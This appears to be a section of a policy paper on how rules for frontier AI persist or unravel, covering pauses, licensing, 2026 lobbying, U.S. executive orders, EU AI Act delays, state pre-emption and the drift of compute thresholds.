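Most developers would have little reason to defend a pause, because it would stop them from building the products their investors expect to profit from. Those investors are rich and well organised, so by Olson's and Stigler's reasoning they should be able to get the pause lifted unless many people actively want to keep it.

The leading developer might be an exception. Suppose it earns $30 billion a year from its models and spends $20 billion on new ones, mainly to stop rivals from overtaking it. A pause would save much of that $20 billion, and the developer could keep selling the best existing model, so it might prefer the pause to the race. But under a cap, rivals could train models up to the same limit and catch up, much as competing airlines used up the profit from regulated fares. Investors who had paid for rapid growth would object even before that happened.

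The 2026 elections showed that the AI industry can raise large amounts of money, though the money may achieve little. Most of the spending came from two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, favours light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, favours stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

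The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in which Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

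These results challenge the assumption that voters will ignore the issue, on which Stigler's explanation of industry influence depends. A company can win a quiet change to a complicated bill more easily than it can persuade voters who are already worried. However, the results don't show that the public would support a pause. Republicans lost for many reasons, and Leicht had predicted that wider political trends would make the AI contests hard to interpret. A voter may also dislike a local data centre because of its noise or electricity use.

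A pause would also have organised supporters outside the industry. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), dozens of signatories asked senators for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits, though not for a pause. They range from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, and might be expected to differ on much else. These groups already exist, so their support would make a restriction durable rather than persistent.

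A pause would create some of its own defenders. A government would need inspectors to check large data centres, along with equipment and legal procedures for detecting secret training. The inspectors would have jobs and specialised knowledge to protect. An international pause would add treaty partners, each restraining itself because it expected the others to do the same. One country's withdrawal could end the agreement, so its partners would press it to stay. The agreement could strengthen as inspections built trust, or collapse quickly if one country stopped trusting the others to comply.

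Opposition might also weaken over time. If computing equipment loses a fifth of its value each year, only about a third of the value is left after five years. Researchers may also move to other fields. Developers would then have less to gain from an immediate restart, but they could still sell their existing models, and the revenue would pay for lobbying. The ban on supersonic flight may have prevented an industry from forming, but a pause on frontier AI imposed now would come too late to do that.

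### The lock-in of unrestricted development

The same mechanisms can protect the absence of regulation. Callander describes a race between policymakers, who need time to learn which rules a new technology requires, and an industry that gains political power as it grows. In his account, people learn about a technology's harms mainly by using it, so policymakers learn what to do as the industry grows, but that growth also makes it harder for them to act.

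Suppose policymakers will know which rules they need once the industry's revenue reaches $80 billion a year, but the industry can block new rules once its revenue reaches $50 billion. Slowing the industry's growth would delay both points without changing their order, so policymakers would still learn too late. To act in time, they would have to learn which rules they need at a lower level of revenue, or make it harder for the industry to turn revenue into political power.

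Callander suggests two ways to do the latter. Congress could give authority to an independent agency before the industry becomes too strong, though the industry might later capture the agency. Or lawmakers could keep the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts with the most jobs and public sympathy, so that no single group of companies has every source of political influence.

Spending on data centres strengthens the industry's motive to resist a cap on training. Suppose a company can build a data centre for $10 billion, and that it will be worth $12 billion if training stays unrestricted but only $7 billion if a cap limits it to running existing models. A cap imposed before construction would cost the company its expected profit of $2 billion, because it would not build, while one imposed afterwards would cost it $5 billion. As in Coate and Morris's model, the company will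 pay more to block the cap once it has invested.

But only part of a data centre's value depends on unrestricted training. A disclosure law would hardly affect that value, and a licence that delayed releases might reduce it only slightly. The investment therefore makes a cap or pause much more expensive, but not every other kind of rule. That cost falls as the equipment ages, unless companies keep replacing it. Customers that have reorganised their work around AI may also oppose a restriction that threatens to make the service worse or more expensive.

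The evidence from 2026 only partly supports Callander's prediction. He pointed to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections, and Leading the Future followed its example. But AI's growth also provoked opposition, especially to data centres. Callander counts public sympathy as a source of political power, along with money and the number and location of the votes a group can deliver. AI companies have plenty of money but have been losing public sympathy. Jacobs and Weaver describe this kind of negative feedback.

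Divisions within the industry have also limited its influence. OpenAI and Anthropic supported audits in Illinois that a technology trade group opposed, and the two main super PAC networks spent millions against each other. Callander would welcome these divisions, because competing companies may reveal information that a united industry would hide. Yet Leading the Future and Anthropic, in its draft bill, both favoured overriding at least some state laws. A federal law that did so could protect developers from stricter state rules even if it required little of them.

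### Which mechanism is strongest

The mechanisms differ enough that "AI regulation" is too broad a category for a prediction about permanence:

| Regime | Main reason it might last | What could end it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | Compliance is cheap and shared rules are convenient | A federal law that replaces it | Moderate |
| Licence | Developers, evaluators and officials learn to work under it | Costly delays or a strong new competitor | Low to moderate |
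| National pause | The public remains worried | Worry fades while companies keep lobbying | Low |
| International pause | Each country expects the others to comply | One important country leaves | Very low |
| No restriction | Companies and customers invest on the assumption that none will come | A serious accident or a wider public backlash | Moderate |

Increasing returns explain why a disclosure law would persist better than public choice does, but their effect is weak because developers have invested so little specifically in the law. The existing laws are too new to show how repeal would work, though their resemblance to earlier company practice is well documented. Mandatory audits could gradually make public choice more important by creating firms that depend on the law for income.

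Licensing is the form of regulation most likely to become locked in, because both the public-choice and increasing-returns accounts apply to it. Licence holders may profit from reduced competition, while developers and examiners acquire skills that would lose value under another system. These effects would take time to develop, and expensive delays could turn even licence holders against the system. Evidence from airlines and taxis makes lock-in plausible, but frontier-AI developers replace their main products every few months, which neither of those industries did.

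A national pause would have the weakest support from either mechanism. It would probably last while people considered the danger serious, but that would reflect continuing support rather than lock-in. An international pause is harder to judge because its survival would depend heavily on what governments expected of one another. Bostrom is right to treat it separately, but his argument shows only how such a pause could become permanent and does not establish how likely that is.

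Unrestricted development already has large companies and investors behind it, so the argument that it could become locked in rests on fewer assumptions than the same argument about a pause. These supporters are most likely to block rules that would make existing data centres much less valuable, and least likely to block disclosure duties that companies can meet cheaply. A government that waits for better evidence may therefore lose the political power to stop developers from training a model but still be able to require reports from them.

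## How frontier-AI rules have been undone, and could be

Governments have had rules for advanced AI for only about three years and have already revoked, postponed or rewritten several. If investment and habit hold a rule in place, rules this young should have been easy to change. Most were, though each case also has other explanations.

### An order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share their safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but never finalized it. The department also set up an AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers.

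President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, and the reporting duty ended with it. Some of what officials had built lasted longer. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes how the new administration restructured the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus from safety to security. Agencies kept their chief AI officers. California and New York adopted the 10²⁶-operation figure in their own laws, probably because it was ready-made and developers already knew it.

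The reporting duty had few defenders. It applied to only a handful of developers, none of them had built much to comply with it, and no outside firm earned money from the reports. This fits Coate and Morris's prediction that a policy will not persist if firms have invested little in response to it. But the president could revoke the order alone, and the 2024 Republican platform had promised revocation, so even an order with much stronger support might have been revoked.

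Government testing returned as federal policy in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Developers can now volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*, some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, though Congress could still pass a law requiring it.

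Order 14110 probably had little to do with this return. Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* attributes the change of course to the arrival of new frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the new order covers, so the centre that survived from the Biden years does not have the leading role.

Liu considers whether the voluntary reviews could become law, as a cybersecurity framework did after NIST, the federal standards agency, published it in 2014. In 2016 officials reorganised the annual audits of federal agencies around the framework. A presidential order in 2017 required agencies to use it, and agencies that used it poorly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Government contractors followed, and states including Ohio and Utah gave companies that used such standards a defence in lawsuits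 over data breaches. By then, revoking the 2017 order would not have removed the framework from contracts or state law.

President Obama's voluntary privacy code of 2012 had no similar support. A bill to make it binding drew criticism from industry and consumer groups, and no member of Congress would sponsor it. Liu attributes the difference to the government's control over its own agencies' budgets and contracts, which did not extend to how Facebook treated its users. Because AI companies want government contracts, Liu expects that AI rules could follow the cybersecurity route. But the cybersecurity framework is still generally voluntary for private infrastructure companies, which suggests that the government's purchasing power can spread a standard without making it law for everyone.

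### What the European Union postponed

The European Union kept its AI Act but gave companies more time to comply. The Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets credit, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, legislators adopted Regulation 2026/1744. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems embedded in products until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for embedded ones, which were originally due to comply by 2 August 2027.

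Developers of general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models, got no such delay. The European Commission could enforce their duties from August 2026, when the Act's transparency duties also began. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) therefore warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause.

Duties that had not yet begun seem to have been easier to change than those already in force. Eight practices that the Act had banned since February 2025 stayed banned, and legislators added a ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, as the European Commission's *AI Act* explains. But *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, overstates the difference when it concludes that legislators rolled back nothing already in force. Companies already had to ensure that their staff understood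 AI, and now they need only take measures to support such understanding. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describe the earlier duty as a burden, especially on smaller firms.

The official reason for the postponement is that preparations were late. Companies did not yet have the technical standards that would show them how to comply, and national governments had been slow to set up the bodies that would assess compliance. Concern about competitiveness also played a part. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause in the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

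The delay covered only high-risk systems, which gives some support to the official reason, that the standards for those systems were unfinished. Developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow. Public choice offers another explanation. Most frontier developers are American, whereas the high-risk rules would have applied to many European firms, which could lobby their own national politicians. The two explanations could both be true, and this comparison alone cannot separate them.

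A firm that had prepared early might have had reason to object to the delay. Suppose it had spent €4 million on preparations and expected compliance to cost another €1.5 million a year. A 16-month delay would save it €2 million, so it would object only if it had expected to gain more than that from unprepared rivals. The €4 million was already spent, so it would not affect the decision. Much of the preparation would keep its value because the duties are still coming, so early movers lose less from a postponement than from repeal. It is unclear how many firms were in this position or what they told legislators.

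Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU has only given itself more time. If the standards are late again in 2027, the case for another postponement will be as strong as it was in 2026. If they are ready and many firms have paid to meet them, legislators will find out whether any of those firms will defend the rules.

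### Overriding the states

States have passed most of the binding AI laws in America, and the quickest way to undo many of them at once is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were trying again to pre-empt state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

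The administration then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme could override a law like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that neither a president nor the commission can override state law in this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

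ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the President's warning. Colorado, however, weakened its 2024 law, which would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the law. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled and about six weeks before the law would have taken effect, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The lawsuits may have sped this up, but the governor had wanted changes since he signed the original law, and the state had already delayed it once. Colorado's duties, like the European ones, were easier to change because nobody had yet had to comply with them.

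In Congress, supporters of pre-emption have been narrowing their proposals. The House draft of June 2026 would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years, and would leave states free to regulate how people use AI. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the minimum that states had set into a federal maximum. The draft would also write existing federal programmes into statute (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). That would protect them from the kind of revocation that ended Executive Order 14110.

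The same sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets and gives no end date for the override. By 19 November Trahan was calling for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

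The bill went to committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after that. Stan reported that Senate negotiators have a draft that would also override state laws. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of other AI bills in the two chambers. Any bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new majorities could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

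A three-year override could last much longer. An overridden state law usually stays on the books, so California could in principle enforce its law again as soon as the override ended. But by then, developers would have organised their compliance around the federal rules, and states might have closed the offices that enforced their own. Companies that preferred a single national rule would ask Congress to renew the override.

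### How a compute threshold loses its reach

A rule for frontier AI can also weaken while its text stays the same. The FRONTIER Act, like the California and New York laws, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. But the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls as developers find better methods. If it falls by a factor of g each year, the threshold that would cover the same ability after t years is:

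threshold = 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ

Suppose g is 3. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6.7 × 10²⁵ next year, and the law would no longer cover it. This is policy drift, which can happen without a campaign for repeal. To keep covering models of the same ability, legislators would have to lower the threshold to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations after three years.

The drift has already begun. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He was responding to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large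 computing clusters, because a developer with a smaller, unmonitored cluster might soon be able to train a dangerous model. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold. One very large model could therefore keep Anthropic under the law. Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework if it also met the bill's financial thresholds, but the law would not require transparency reports for its new models below 10²⁶ operations. The drift would thus exempt individual models first, and would exempt a whole company only if it never trained a model above the threshold.

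A fixed threshold can also drift the other way. As computing becomes cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, and the law may start to cover models that are no longer near the frontier. The FRONTIER Act deals with this second problem by letting a new under secretary of commerce raise the threshold by rule. The first problem calls for lowering the threshold, but the Act's official summary mentions no power to do so. Congress would have to lower it by amending the law, and a company that benefits from drift needs only to block the amendment.

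Other laws are more flexible. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. California's law requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, though the legislature has to vote on them.

Drift has a different meaning for a cap on training. If a government banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations and didn't change the number, developers could keep improving their models under the cap, so the ban would become looser every year without a vote. This should reassure someone who fears that a pause would become permanent, but someone who wants to stop progress would need the government to keep lowering the number.

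Legislators could measure models' abilities directly instead. Order 14409 requires officials to test models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold on the results. Such a threshold does not drift as training gets cheaper, but the tests are classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it still makes sense.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that developers would apply to themselves, based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would commit not to pass each limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees three drawbacks in basing limits on loss. One is that pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, when developers teach it to solve problems and write code, so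 a developer could improve a model considerably without approaching the limit.

### End dates, reviews and triggers

Lawmakers who worry about lock-in can decide at the start whether a rule will last until it is repealed or expire unless it is renewed. The choice matters most when the legislature is deadlocked. Suppose that in a given year supporters have a 55 percent chance of being able to pass a renewal, opponents have a 15 percent chance of being able to pass a repeal, and there is a 30 percent chance that neither side can pass anything. A permanent rule has an 85 percent chance of surviving the year, but a rule due to expire that year has only a 55 percent chance, because deadlock would end it.

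Several common devices therefore lead to different results if nobody acts:

| Device | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | The three-year override in the June 2026 House draft |
| Review date | The rule stays as it is | California's annual recommendations |
| Readiness trigger with a final date | The rule begins on the final date | The Commission's first plan for high-risk AI |
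| Short renewable order | The restriction ends | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act |
| Capability trigger | The rule follows the latest test | Order 14409's cyber threshold |

Legislatures often renew temporary laws, especially those that raise money or give the government powers. Britain's income tax has formally been temporary since 1842, and Parliament renews it every year. The American Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire in 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until 2020. Congress also made most of the temporary tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 permanent. Since 1977, Texas has periodically set dates for abolishing its state agencies, but it has kept most of those it reviewed.

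Restrictions on an industry may be less likely to be renewed. The federal ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, and Congress let it lapse in 2004. Gun makers and gun owners only had to stop Congress from voting to renew it. These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often AI laws would be renewed. But they fit Olson's reasoning about who has the stronger motive to act when a law is about to expire.

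A useful law can also expire because of an unrelated dispute. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about threats. It lapsed briefly in 2025, and in June 2026 a long-term renewal was still stuck, partly because some politicians objected to the government's cybersecurity agency, as Roll Call reported. An AI safety law with a sunset clause could expire the same way even if most legislators supported it.

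An end date also changes how developers prepare for a rule. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on a reporting system that would save it $5 million a year over writing reports by hand. The system would take four years to pay for itself, so the developer will not build it for a rule it expects to last three. Without that investment, the developer has less to lose if the rule ends, but it also pays more to comply each year, which gives it more reason to oppose renewal.

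The best argument for sunset clauses is Freitas-Groff's finding that policies often survive because people stop thinking about them. A sunset clause forces legislators to reconsider a rule. It works less well when a firm is willing to pay for renewal, as in Coate and Morris's model. So sunset clauses seem better suited to rules that people might forget than to rules that give a few companies a valuable privilege.

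Review dates avoid accidental repeal, but legislators can ignore a review's results or use them to make a rule stricter. The AI Act requires regular review of its list of banned practices, and the 2026 amendment made the list longer.

The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties start once it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a final date by which they would start regardless. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. A readiness trigger ties the start of a rule to the reason for its delay, but it also gives power to whoever decides when the standards and support are ready. Companies that help write technical standards could also postpone their own duties by working slowly. A fixed date prevents this, though the duties may then start before the standards are ready.

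Capability triggers need trustworthy tests. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, notes that commitments of the form "if a model can do this, then we will take that precaution" rely on accurate evaluations, and argues that evaluations are not on course to support them. The problem may be getting worse, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that would let AI speed up AI research are becoming harder to measure. These abilities are among those a safety rule would most need to track. If the best models can all pass a test, a trigger based on it can no longer show which of them are dangerous.

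The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are the most carefully limited of these devices. The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh written finding. Each order would have to state what would end it, and the secretary would have to justify it in a hearing. To stop a model for a year, the secretary would need one provisional order followed by four written findings.

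Under the bill, the restriction would end if officials kept putting off a decision, whereas Bostrom's swimmer stays out of the water by doing nothing. The design works best against a specific danger that officials can document every three months, and offers little protection against one that many experts suspect but nobody can show to be imminent.

### Ways out of each regime

The easiest way to loosen a licensing regime is to let more companies in. An agency could accept approvals from other countries, or quickly approve models that closely resemble ones it has already examined. A legislature could also make approval automatic unless the agency rejects an application within, say, 90 days, so that delay would no longer protect existing companies.

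Buying out the licence holders should cost much less than it would for taxis, because each AI model soon becomes obsolete. An advantage worth $200 million a year for ever has a present value of $4 billion at 5 percent interest. If its value halves every year, it brings in only $400 million in total. But voters would be hard to persuade that the world's richest technology companies deserved any compensation, and opening the market would cost taxpayers much less.

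The evaluators may become more entrenched than the developers. The FRONTIER Act would license independent organisations to assess the safety practices of the largest developers. If the government licensed only three or four evaluators, each would have more to lose, and so more reason to defend its privilege, than if twenty competed. The bill would require Congress's auditor to report every year on the state of this market and the evaluators' independence, which could reveal such a problem early.

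A disclosure law is more likely to be replaced by another disclosure law than to disappear, and its later effects depend on how legislators write the replacement. Suppose three states each have a 10 percent chance of repealing their laws within a decade, and the decisions are independent. The chance that all three repeal them is 0.1 percent. If a single federal law with the same 10 percent chance of repeal replaces the state laws, all the duties are 100 times as likely to disappear. The real difference would be smaller because the same companies would lobby in every state, but repealing one law would still be easier than repealing three.

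Floor pre-emption would keep some of that protection, because a state could maintain its stricter law, which would remain if Congress later repealed the federal one. But developers would still face different rules in different states, so they would have less reason to support the federal law. An international standard could replace domestic laws in a similar way. The largest American developers already have to meet the EU's duties for general-purpose models to sell there, so repeal at home would save them only part of their compliance costs.

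How quickly a pause could end depends on who imposed it. If it rested on an executive order, a president could revoke the order in a day, as happened to Executive Order 14110. Ending a pause set by statute would require a vote in Congress, which the pause's opponents could fail to get for years. The FRONTIER Act would make its short emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A future president would therefore need new legislation to impose a longer pause on those grounds.

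New safety evidence is the most defensible reason to lift a pause, but researchers must be able to gather it during the pause. They could test new monitoring methods on existing models, much as biologists studied recombinant DNA under containment. Success there would not prove that the methods work on more capable models, so a government could allow one larger training run under close supervision and study the result before deciding about the next. Officials would need to say in advance which results would justify another run.

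A single country's departure might be enough to undo an international pause. Treaties commonly let members leave after giving notice, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Suppose an AI treaty needed five countries, each with an independent 5 percent chance of leaving in any year. The treaty would have about a 77 percent chance of surviving its first year and an 8 percent chance of surviving ten. Inspections and the threat of sanctions could lower the yearly risk. But the more the members rely on such threats, the harder it becomes for any of them to leave when new evidence suggests that the pause is no longer necessary.
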